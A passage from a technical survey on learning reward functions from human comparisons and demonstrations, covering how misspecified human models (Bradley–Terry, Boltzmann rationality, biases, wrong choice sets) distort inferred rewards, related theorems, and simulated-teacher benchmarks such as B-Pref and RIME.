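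If all three pairs come up equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the movements by the share of comparisons each wins. A wins 55% of its comparisons, B wins 67.5% and C wins 27.5%, so B comes first. The fitted model gives A a 41% chance of beating B, while the real figure is 55%. A million more answers would leave the estimate at about 41%, but leaving out the comparisons between B and C would put A first. So the learned reward depends on the experimenter's choice of pairs as well as on the teacher's values.

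A learner whose choice formula matches the teacher's can still learn the wrong reward if it cannot represent the true one. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. The choice of language model limits which rewards DPO can express. Even when the answers exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula that DPO assumes, DPO ends up with the closest reward it can express, where closeness depends on how often each pair was compared. The result can reverse a preference, and the trained model can earn less reward than it did before training. An experimenter who takes the true reward from the learner's own set of candidates will never see this failure.

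### A collision penalty that comes out half as large

A learner can fit every answer perfectly and still act badly. In one example, a delivery robot earns 1 point for each unit of progress and loses 2 for each collision. The teacher knows these values but gives events in the first half of a clip only half their weight, as a person might if their memory of the beginning had faded. In every clip the teacher sees, collisions happen in the first half and progress in the second.

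To the teacher, the value of a clip is then

value = progress − ½ · 2 · collisions = progress − collisions

The learner assumes that the teacher adds up the rewards evenly, so its formula for the same clip is

return = progress − c · collisions

with c unknown. Setting c = 1 reproduces the teacher's choice probabilities exactly. The KL divergence is zero, and testing the learner on new clips of the same kind would reveal nothing either. With β = 1 and 10,000 comparisons between clips that differ by one collision, the 95% confidence interval for c would run from about 0.96 to 1.04. The true penalty is 2.

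Now the robot finds a shortcut that brings 1.5 units of extra progress but causes one collision. Under the learned reward, the shortcut is worth 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, so the robot takes it. Its true value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. A matching teacher would have given early events their full weight, so the learner would have found c = 2 and the robot would have rejected the shortcut. The experimenter would have reported no performance loss.

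Other clips would have led to a different penalty. Suppose that some comparisons differ by one early collision and others by one late collision, while separate comparisons fix the value of progress at 1. The teacher avoids an early collision 73% of the time and a late one 88% of the time. The learner has only one penalty for both, so it settles on the value that predicts the average rate:

| Share of collision comparisons with an early collision | Learned penalty | Learned value of the shortcut |
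|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| 90% | 1.08 | +0.42 |
| 50% | 1.42 | +0.08 |
| 10% | 1.86 | −0.36 |
| 0% | 2.00 | −0.50 |

The same teacher and learner can thus produce a robot that takes the shortcut or one that refuses it, depending on the clips. In the mixed cases, the experimenter could notice the problem by sorting the teacher's answers by when the collision happened. At 50%, the learner predicts that the teacher avoids a collision 81% of the time, whether it is early or late, but the sorted answers would show rates of 73% and 88%. The first row has no mix of early and late collisions, so the experimenter can't make this comparison there.

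### Nearly certain of the wrong reward

A mistake about the noise level does harm when there are few answers. In the coffee arm example, suppose two sets of weights are equally probable and disagree about every question. If one set scores a clip higher by 1, the other scores it lower by 1. The learner assumes β = 5 and asks three questions.

Each answer multiplies the odds of the reward it supports by exp(5), about 148. If two answers support one reward and the third supports the other, two opposing answers cancel, and the learner gives the majority's reward a probability of 99.3%. If all three agree, the probability is above 99.999%. The learner is therefore at least 99.3% confident after three answers, and its accuracy depends on how often the majority is wrong. A teacher with β = 5 gives a wrong answer 0.67% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a teacher with β = 1.

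| Wrong answers out of three | Reward that the learner settles on | Frequency, teacher with β = 5 | Frequency, teacher with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the true one | 98.0% | 39.1% |
| 1 | the true one | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| 2 | the wrong one | 0.013% | 15.9% |
| 3 | the wrong one | 0.00003% | 1.9% |

With the matching teacher, the learner ends up with the wrong reward in about 0.013% of runs, so an experimenter who simulates 1,000 users will most likely see no failures. With the β = 1 teacher, it does so in about 18% of runs, or roughly 180 users in 1,000, and in every one of these failures the learner is more than 99% sure. A learner that knew the teacher's true β would be 73% sure after a split vote and could ask another question.

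The matching test would also make the learner's confidence look justified. When the learner is 99.3% sure after a split vote, it is right 99.3% of the time with the β = 5 teacher but only 73% of the time with the β = 1 teacher.

This error shrinks as answers accumulate, unlike the one caused by the faded memory in the delivery example. After 15 answers from the β = 1 teacher, the majority is wrong in 2.7% of runs. A learner with a wrong β can still find the true reward, because the teacher picks the better clip more often than not. The risk is that an overconfident learner will stop too early. A developer can catch the error by fitting β to the answers, since split votes occur in 59% of runs with the β = 1 teacher, while the learner's model predicts them in only 2%.

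### Why a failure tells more than a success

A method that fails with a matching teacher has failed under the conditions it was designed for. The cause may be the test's settings, such as too few answers or a β so low that the answers are random, but an experimenter can rule this out by changing the settings. If the method still fails, there is little reason to expect it to do better with people, who will depart from its model in ways that nobody planned. Passing the test is much less informative, because a method can pass whether its model of people is good or bad.

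Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposed methods would work with people. Suppose also that the matching test passes 95% of the methods that would work and 80% of those that would not, because the latter fail with people through a wrong human model, which the simulated teacher shares. A pass then raises the probability that a method works with people from 50% to 54%, and a failure lowers it to 20%.

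Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, give a real example from weather forecasting. They fed four AI weather models perfect temperature data and checked whether the models' other predictions, such as winds, improved. They describe this as an upper-bound test because the data contain no noise. One model, GraphCast, became unstable when given temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere and recovered when they left out the top 11, a failure that faulty measurements cannot explain. The improvements in the other models are weaker evidence about the value of new instruments, because the reference data come from the same archives that the models learned from. Those data do draw on real observations, which makes them better than a free-running simulation.

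In reward learning, Knox and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in the partial-return model itself. Add a constant k to the reward of every step. The return of a clip with L steps rises by kL, and for two clips of equal length the difference is

(R_A + kL) − (R_B + kL) = R_A − R_B

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on this difference, so every choice probability stays the same. The learner cannot detect the constant from any number of answers.

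Whether this matters depends on how the task ends. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, which ends the episode. A direct route takes 5 steps and earns −5, while wandering for 100 steps earns −100. Now add 2 to every step. The direct route earns +5 and wandering earns +100, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal. Both reward functions fit the teacher's answers equally well, so the learner can learn either, even though the teacher uses exactly the formula the learner assumes.

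A matching teacher can expose this flaw, as Knox and colleagues found in grid worlds where episodes end at a goal. They propose the *regret preference model*, which assumes that people compare clips by how far each departs from optimal behaviour. This model avoids the flaw because a constant that changes the best behaviour also changes which clips depart from it. But an experimenter can hide the flaw without noticing. If every episode lasts 100 steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so their ranking does not change. Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why researchers so often fix the length of episodes. A method tested this way can still fail in a task that ends when the robot is done.

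The teacher's noise level can also hide or create a failure. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a safe action earns 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to win or to lose 10 points. If winning earns 11, the risky action is worth +0.5 on average, which is better than the safe action. If winning earns 9, it is worth −0.5, which is worse. A teacher who compares single outcomes without error ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the learner cannot find out which action is better. A teacher who makes errors provides that information, because the error rate depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value. At β = 1, the teacher would wrongly prefer safety to winning about once in 60,000 answers if winning earns 11 and once in 8,100 if it earns 9, so the learner would need tens of thousands of answers to tell the cases apart. At β = 0.1, the teacher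 is noisier and picks the win 75% of the time if it earns 11 and 71% if it earns 9, so a thousand answers would usually be enough. The noisier teacher is therefore easier to learn from in this task, and a matching test at a single β could pass or fail depending on the β chosen.

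## How much is lost when the human model is wrong

An experimenter can measure the loss from a wrong human model by giving two learners the same feedback. One learner interprets the feedback with the formula that produced it, and the other uses a different formula. The gap between their scores is the loss. Most such experiments concern *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. As with comparisons, more data does not close the gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that under a wrong model the inferred reward is still well defined but may differ from the demonstrator's.

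### Biases as changes to the Bellman update

Chan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They built their simulated people from the Bellman update, a standard way to calculate how good it is to be in a state s:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the states s′ that could follow. P is the probability of each, r is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Repeating the update until the values settle gives the best policy. Changing one part of the update simulates a person with a particular bias.

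| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum | Boltzmann noise | Picks better actions more often, but not always |
| P, raised to the power n and rescaled | Illusion of control | With n = 2, treats an 80% chance as 94% |
| P, weighted towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Expects luck, or bad luck |
| r, replaced by a logarithm, with losses multiplied by c | Prospect bias | Hardly notices the size of large rewards and may fear losses more |
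| The sum of present and future reward | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| γ, or the number of updates | Myopia | Ignores or neglects what comes later |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random tasks with ten states and two actions each. Three states had a reward, and each reward could take four values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated person demonstrated 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation could not add errors. Its score was the log loss, −ln(probability given to the true reward function), averaged over many runs. A learner that ignored the demonstrations and gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score ln 64, or 4.16.

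When the learner knew the person's bias, the kind of bias affected its score modestly. When it instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, the damage to its score was far larger, and it could do worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. This can happen because log loss penalizes confident errors. For example, if the learner gives the true reward a probability of 0.1%, the loss is 6.9.

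In a gridworld, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because the larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, so it wrongly infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

The learner did not need an exact model to avoid most of this loss. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength clearly did better than one that assumed Boltzmann behavior. Even assuming the wrong kind of myopia helped. A learner that assumed a low discount factor beat the Boltzmann learner when the person planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and the same was true with the two kinds of myopia swapped.

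These results are encouraging, but they probably make the better models look more effective than they would be with real people. The learner with the correct model gets a best-case score because its teacher matches that model exactly. The learner with a roughly correct model chose from the same list of biases the experimenters used to build the simulated person, whereas real people mix biases, some of which nobody has described. Learning a bias from data is also harder than choosing one from a list. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Shah and others that brought very limited benefit, which Shah's group blamed on a brittle neural network. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If a learner infers both the reward and the bias from a single stream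 of behaviour, and prefers the simplest joint explanation, some degenerate explanations will always fit.

### Why a biased person can be more informative

Chan and colleagues found that, with 30 steps of behaviour and a learner that knew the bias, every type of bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that taught the learner more than rational behaviour did. They had expected a perfectly rational person to be the best teacher.

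The simplest case has one state and two actions. One action earns a positive reward θ and the other earns 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so the learner finds out nothing about the size of θ. The learner can infer θ from how often a Boltzmann-rational person takes the wrong action, as it could with the noisy teacher who chose between a safe and a risky action. How much the learner can find out depends on how much the behaviour changes with the reward. Chan and colleagues measure this as the mutual information between reward and policy, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one from knowing the other.

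They found the same effect in a driving task. A simulated driver tries to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the learner has to work out which of four possible weights the driver gives to speed. The driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner knows which.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of learned and true weights | Return from acting on the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
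| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The learner learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Its log loss was close to 1.386, the value for a learner that knows nothing and has four candidates to choose from. This driver always merged, however much it cared about speed. The short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which revealed their preference.

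The last two columns come from a different learner, which looks for a single best set of weights. Chan and colleagues started its search at the true weights to keep it from getting stuck, which would be impossible for a deployed learner. In these columns, planning three steps ahead gave the most accurate weights, but planning five steps ahead gave a higher return.

Misspecification is still a concern, because the extra information is available only to a learner with the right model. A learner with the wrong model misreads the same behaviour.

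### Two theorems about small errors

Chan and colleagues compared quite different kinds of people, but a developer who has improved a human model will want to know whether the small remaining error can still ruin the result. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one theorem showing that it can and another giving conditions under which it cannot.

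Let θ\* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ the ones the learner infers by maximum likelihood. Let π\*(a | s; θ) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and π̃(a | s; θ) the probability under the learner's model. The bad news applies to any task with continuous actions, any learner's model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance ε above zero. There is always a possible person for whom

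KL(π\* ‖ π̃) < ε in every state and for every reward, but

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ · (the largest squared distance between any two candidates)

So the human model can be almost perfect while the inferred reward is far off. The theorem also rules out bad luck in the sense of unlikely demonstrations, because every demonstrated action is the one with the highest probability density for this person.

The proof depends on a special construction. Suppose the person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like low or high settings. The learner sees one choice, at 1, and infers that the person likes high settings. The person actually likes low settings but also has a huge, inexplicable fondness for a sliver of the dial next to 1. If the sliver is thin enough, it barely changes the overall probabilities, so the KL divergence stays tiny, but the person would also hardly ever choose a setting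 inside it. Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely in practice because it puts the slivers exactly where the demonstrations are. It is also unavailable when the person chooses between two clips, because two options don't contain a thin range of settings.

The good news needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameters, must have a single peak and curve downwards at least as strongly as some constant c > 0. Then

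average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) · average of KL(π\* ‖ π̃)

where the average on the right covers the states the person visits, at the true reward. With unlimited demonstrations, a short argument explains the bound. Let f(θ) be the average KL divergence between what the person really does and what the learner's model predicts under θ. The learner picks the θ̃ that makes f smallest. Because f curves upwards,

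f(θ\*) ≥ f(θ̃) + (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²

Since f(θ̃) cannot be negative, the squared error is at most (2/c) · f(θ\*), where f(θ\*) is the error of the human model. Hong and colleagues assume that both the person and the learner's model are log-concave. This version requires log-concavity only of the learner's model, a property a developer can check without knowing anything about people.

The bound can hold even when the robot acts badly. The delivery robot with the forgetful teacher learned a collision penalty of 1 when the true one was 2, so it takes a shortcut it should refuse. At the true penalty, the learner's formula predicts that the teacher avoids an early collision 88% of the time, but the teacher actually does so 73% of the time. The KL divergence between the two is 0.083. For penalties between 0 and 2, c is 0.105, so the bound allows a squared error of about 1.6. The actual squared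 error is 1, which is well within the bound.

Hong and colleagues also bound the model error for two particular biases. For a person who discounts at γ\* when the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

This shows that the error vanishes as the discounts converge, but the bound is too loose to be of much use. With five actions, rewards up to 4, and discounts of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 667, while the squared reward error in their gridworlds cannot exceed 9.

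*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to comparisons. The learner cannot see the full state of the world and estimates it with an imperfect model of how the world changes. The error in those estimates appears as a separate term in the bound on the reward, alongside the usual error from having too few answers.

### Does log-concavity hold?

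Hong and colleagues defend their assumption with the intuition that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch if chocolate becomes more rewarding. They also give a counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which the value of going up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. This would happen if the person could reach two goals by going up, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ. Going up is then the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

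If the alternative is always worth 6, which fits those ranges, the person goes up 95% of the time when θ = 1, 27% when θ = 5 and 95% when θ = 9. The curve has two peaks, so a learner that sees the person go up cannot tell whether θ is 1 or 9. If no other behaviour separates the two values, even a tiny bias can switch the estimate from one to the other.

This problem comes from the maximum in the Bellman update. The value of an action includes the value of the best actions that can follow it, and which actions are best changes with the reward, so any demonstration that involves planning can have this problem. Comparisons between two fixed clips with a linear reward avoid it, because they leave nothing to plan and the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability never has two separate peaks. The logarithm can still be nearly flat when the answers are almost certain or when the clips never vary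 in some feature, which makes c tiny and the bound useless.

Hong and colleagues take their experiments as a sign that many natural biases satisfy the assumption. But they plotted the error of the human model against the error of the reward, and a smooth relation between the two is weaker evidence than a direct check of the curvature.

### From gridworlds to ten people

Hong and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong human model in three gridworld layouts, each 8 by 4 cells. The goal gave a reward of 3, a nearer waypoint gave 1, and lava gave 0. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the goal's reward, and it assumed the person was noisily optimal and had correct beliefs. One simulated person underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal past the lava. Another discounted future rewards too heavily and settled for the waypoint. As the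 researchers increased each bias from zero, the reward error grew with the model error, and small model errors led to small reward errors in all three layouts.

In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, the unknown was the pad's horizontal position. One simulated pilot misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft. Another was still learning, which Hong and colleagues imitated by stopping the pilot's training early. The results looked the same. But each pilot simulated this way had a fixed skill level. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people assumes their policy stays fixed, and instead studies people whose policy changes over time.

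To test a more realistic bias, Hong and colleagues had 10 people play a version of the game with simpler controls, then trained a policy to imitate their pooled games. The policy often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because people misjudged gravity. It served as the teacher, and the learner's model was a mixture of this policy and near-optimal play. The reward error fell steadily as the policy's share of the mixture rose.

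This is the best evidence in the paper that real biases behave like the simulated ones, but it is limited. When the mixture is all imitation, the teacher matches the learner's model, so the error had to be small at that end. The experiment could only show whether the error falls smoothly as the share of imitation grows. A researcher improving a human model does not know which model fits the real person and cannot move straight towards it. The experiment also pooled ten people, which removes the differences between them, and the learner had only one number to find.

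### Options the person never had

A wrong choice set can mislead the learner even when the learner's choice formula is right, as with the joystick user who could not avoid spilling the coffee. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give another example, a shopper who buys expensive peanuts without noticing the cheap ones.

They tested such errors in four mazes of 20 by 20 squares, with lava, a goal and a reward or penalty for each step. The simulated person gave the best demonstration on their own list. Two learners then interpreted it, one using the person's list and the other using a different list. The table shows how much ground-truth reward the second learner lost compared with the first, averaged over 24 cases per row. The "best option" is the best demonstration on either list.

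| Could the person show the best option? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Shorter | 0.04 |
| Yes | Longer | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Longer | 0.228 |
| No | Partly different | 2.059 |

The median was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The mean in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

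The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists swaps the two learners, which turns a loss into an equal gain. This holds if the person would give the same demonstration from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero when both orders are equally likely.

The disasters happen when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose the person can only take routes through six or seven squares of lava and chooses six, but the robot assumes the options were six, three and none. It starts with two equally likely rewards, −1 or +1 for each square of lava, and assumes β = 1. It would infer a 73% probability that the person dislikes lava if it had the correct list, but with its own list it infers 0.25% and seeks out more lava.

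Freedman and colleagues advise designers to err towards a long list of the options that the robot assumes the person could choose. Jonnavittula and Losey prove, however, that too long a list can make a robot certain of the wrong reward. The advice suits cases where the person could show the best option, because they would have rejected the extra options anyway. When the person could not show it, the robot mistakes their inability for a preference. In the lava example, adding the seven-square route to the robot's list raises the probability of the right answer only from 0.25% to 0.9%. A larger gain would require removing the routes that the person could not take.

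Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In one more natural test, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the place to stop. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this small difference led to a loss of 0.666.

### Which errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

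Experiments can test only some of the ways a human model can be wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out all the errors to which three common human models are robust, assuming unlimited demonstrations. The paper calls a model robust to an error if every reward function it fits to the person's behaviour is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can be strict, meaning that both rewards rank all policies in the same order, or lenient, meaning only that they have the same best policies.

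Under the strict standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β. Under the lenient standard, it tolerates any person who takes the best actions more often than the others in every state. This includes a person who errs one time in ten regardless of the stakes, but not a short-sighted person. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal person tolerates no error. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the person balances reward against keeping their actions random. Under the strict standard, it tolerates only a wrong weight on the randomness.

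The lenient result does not extend to the example of the three movements, because the learner there has too few free numbers. Skalse and Abate let the reward vary freely across states and actions, so some reward function fits any pattern of choices exactly. Three movements have only two independent differences in value, which cannot fit three unrelated choice probabilities. Bradley–Terry could therefore rank the second-best movement first even though the better movement won most comparisons in each pair. A learner with a few reward features is limited in the same way, so the lenient guarantee does not automatically cover it.

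The result for β agrees with the rescaling argument for linear rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, as long as no cap on the parameters prevents the rescaling, the demonstrator's shortfall, measured by the learner's standard, is at most proportional to (β_T/β_L − 1)². The bound is therefore 25 times smaller when β is 10% off than when it is 50% off. Baur and colleagues also ran their test of a wrong β with demonstrations, using β = 0.1 for the teacher and 10 for the learner.

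Skalse and Abate also showed that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount or wrong beliefs about how actions work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between two reward functions by how differently they rank policies, from 0 for the same order to 1 for the opposite order. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. However close a wrong discount is to the real one, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

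For example, suppose a detour gives a reward of 95 at once and a penalty of 100 one step later, while the direct route gives no reward. At a discount of 0.96, the detour is worth 95 − 96 = −1. A person who discounts at 0.94 values it at 95 − 94 = +1 and, with β = 1, takes it 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the person discounts at 0.96 infers from these choices that the detour is worth +1, so the robot takes the detour even though it is the worse route.

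Wrong beliefs about movement are similarly damaging. Suppose that on a slippery floor, a step to the right is equally likely to land straight ahead or on either diagonal. One reward function gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing straight ahead and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. No behaviour on the slippery floor can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every step lands straight ahead, the first rewards going right and the second penalises it.

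Their most general theorem covers every human model in which small changes to the reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann model. None of these models is robust to small changes in the person's policy. For example, a person with β = 1 picks an option 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01 and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01, so a shift of half a percentage point reverses the conclusion about which option is better. Requiring larger rewards doesn't help, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave the behaviour almost unchanged.

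### How the optimists and pessimists can both be right

Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between parameters. In the detour example, a learner that already knows the cost of 100 would infer an immediate payment of 97 instead of 95. This error is about 2% by Hong and colleagues' measure, but as large as possible by Skalse and Abate's, because the robot now ranks the two routes in the wrong order. The robot loses 1 point, which is small compared with payments of around 100 but is the whole difference in value between the routes.

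For a robot that will act on the learned reward, the ranking matters more. This favours the pessimists' measure, but not necessarily their conclusion, because their theorems are about the worst case. One pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee, even if nearly all others are harmless. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the bad cases. For instance, if only one transition gives any reward, a wrong discount no longer affects which policy is best. But ordinary choices such as borrowing money or staying up late offer a benefit now that almost cancels a loss later, and these are the cases where people's discounting is most likely to lead them astray.

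The experiments are consistent with most small errors doing little harm and a few doing a great deal. Hong and colleagues gradually increased single biases in tasks with one unknown and found no sudden failures. Freedman and colleagues found a median loss of zero and a worst case of 24.7. The large average losses that Chan and colleagues found are in log loss and come from treating a whole class of biased people as merely noisy. This error is larger than those covered by the theorems about small deviations, and designers make it by default. The optimists' results support working on better human models, but they do not show that the Boltzmann model is close enough to real people for its error to count as small.

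Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated biases, which researchers chose partly because they could write them as equations. A person who is short-sighted in the same way at every step is as artificial as one who is Boltzmann-rational. Comparing two such formulas shows that a wrong human model can do substantial harm to reward learning, but not how much harm the Boltzmann model does with actual people. Of the experiments by Chan, Hong, Freedman and their colleagues, only the Lunar Lander test with ten players used human behaviour, and even there a program that imitated the players taught the learner.

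## Choosing simulated teachers that break the learner's assumptions

A learner's human model combines several assumptions, and an experimenter can test them one at a time. For each assumption, such as which quantity the teacher judges or which options it chooses from, the experimenter writes a teacher that departs from the learner's formula on that point and keeps the rest. If the learner then does badly, the experimenter knows which assumption to suspect. A *held-out teacher* is a simulated teacher whose behaviour lies outside the learner's human model and which nobody used to design or tune the learner. It is easy to let a teacher influence the learner's design or tuning by accident, and that teacher is then no longer held out.

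### B-Pref's six teachers

The usual starting point is B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Earlier papers had mostly used a teacher that always picks the better clip, which they considered unrealistic. They wrote one program, SimTeacher, that produces this teacher and five flawed ones. It takes two clips and the ground-truth reward and goes through four steps:

1. If even the better clip's return is below a "skip" threshold, discard the question.
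2. If the two returns differ by less than an "equal" threshold, answer that the clips are equally good.
3. Otherwise, draw an answer from the Bradley–Terry formula with rationality coefficient β. The value of a clip of H steps is Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t, so with γ below 1 the early steps count for less.
4. Reverse that answer with probability ε.

| Teacher | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β = ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always picks the clip with the higher return |
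| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs, mostly on close calls |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one answer in ten, however wide the gap |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | Equal threshold above 0 | Reports ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |

Each flawed teacher differs from Oracle in one setting. Skip and Equal use a threshold set at 10% of what the agent currently earns, on average, over a stretch as long as the clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves. With 50-step clips and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 1 point when the agent earns 200 points per episode and 4.5 points when it earns 900. If two clips are 3 points apart, Equal therefore prefers one of them early in training but calls the same pair a tie later.

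In two of the benchmark's four tasks, a simulated body with two or four legs learns to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. Lee and colleagues compared two learners. PrefPPO is their version of a 2017 method that learns a reward from comparisons and trains a policy on it. PEBBLE also reuses old experience, relabelling it whenever the learned reward changes. Both explored without any reward before the first question. Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE did better on most tasks, especially with the robot arm. Both learners did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the four-legged walker, Skip and Equal led to better results than Oracle, so a teacher that departs from the learner's formula can help.

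### Why the matching teacher was hard

Both learners did poorly with Stoc, even though it uses the formula they assume, with the same β. A matching formula guarantees only that the true reward will be the best explanation of the answers given enough of them, and a thousand may be too few.

The learners' choice of questions probably made this worse. Stoc makes most of its errors on near-ties. In the walking tasks, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, Stoc picks the better of two 50-step clips 99.3% of the time when they differ by 0.1 per step (5 points in total), but only 73% of the time when they differ by 0.02 per step (1 point). Both learners asked about pairs on which their three reward networks disagreed. In a separate experiment with the Equal teacher, Lee and colleagues found that such rules select more ties than random selection does.

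The match is also limited because a tanh function keeps the learned reward between −1 and 1 at every step. That range is wide enough for the walking tasks, but not for a task whose rewards span more than 2 points. If two clips differ only at one step, where one clip earns 5 points more, Stoc picks that clip 99.3% of the time. The learner can predict at most an 88% chance of that choice, because its rewards for the two clips at that step can differ by no more than 2.

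Oracle does not match the learner's β, yet it is much easier to learn from than Stoc. A poor score with Stoc therefore doesn't indicate that the learner's human model is wrong, nor does a good score with Oracle indicate that the learner is robust to a wrong model.

### What the six teachers leave out

All six teachers start from the rewards within the clip. None of them considers what happens after the clip ends, lacks an option, misunderstands the robot or repeats a mistake for the same reason. Only Myopic changes how the teacher values a clip, and its effect depends on the clips. With γ = 0.9, the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight. But if the robot walks steadily, a teacher would judge the clip much the same from the last ten steps as from all fifty.

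Using one flaw at a time helps isolate its effect, but can also hide it. Suppose two clips are identical except that one has a collision in its first step, with a penalty of 2 points. Myopic shrinks this penalty to about 0.01. Because its β is infinite, it still picks the clip without the collision every time. If its β were 1, it would do so only 50.3% of the time. The delivery robot's forgetful teacher did lasting damage because it combined a fading memory with ordinary noise. Lee and colleagues note that SimTeacher can combine flaws, but they don't combine them in their own tests.

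### Methods built for the test's own errors

Developers can also design a method around a public list of teachers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed *RIME* to make PEBBLE robust to wrong answers. They started with the Mistake teacher because it had significantly reduced performance in B-Pref. RIME uses its current reward model to estimate how likely each answer is. It ignores very unlikely answers, using a cutoff that changes during training, and reverses any answer with a predicted probability below 0.1%. This suits random reversals because many of them fall on pairs where one clip is obviously better.

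In the main test, the Mistake teacher reversed up to 30% of its answers. Averaged over the error rates, RIME pressed the button in 86% of trials and PEBBLE in 50%. RIME also did better on four of the other five tasks. On the fifth, a running task called Cheetah, RIME scored 602 and PEBBLE 605.

Cheng and colleagues then tried Oracle, Skip, Equal and Myopic, and took the good results as a sign that RIME would also work with people. The results give only limited support for this, because Oracle, Skip and Equal never prefer the clip with the lower return, and Myopic made little difference. On the two-legged walker, RIME scored 959 with Oracle and 952 with Myopic.

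Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers were wrong when measured against a hand-written reward. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This test provides better evidence than the extra teachers do, though it covers only one task. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that more closely resemble human ones.

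Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested RIME on errors that it was not built for in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They reversed the same share of answers either at random or on particular pairs, such as clips that look alike or clips that differ in how hard the joints push. One version reverses the answers about pairs that the learner's current reward model scores as nearly equal. RIME has trouble detecting these errors. When its model gives each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, neither answer looks unlikely, so a wrong one can pass the filter.

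| Task | Placement of errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Cheetah | Model's closest calls | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Two-legged walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
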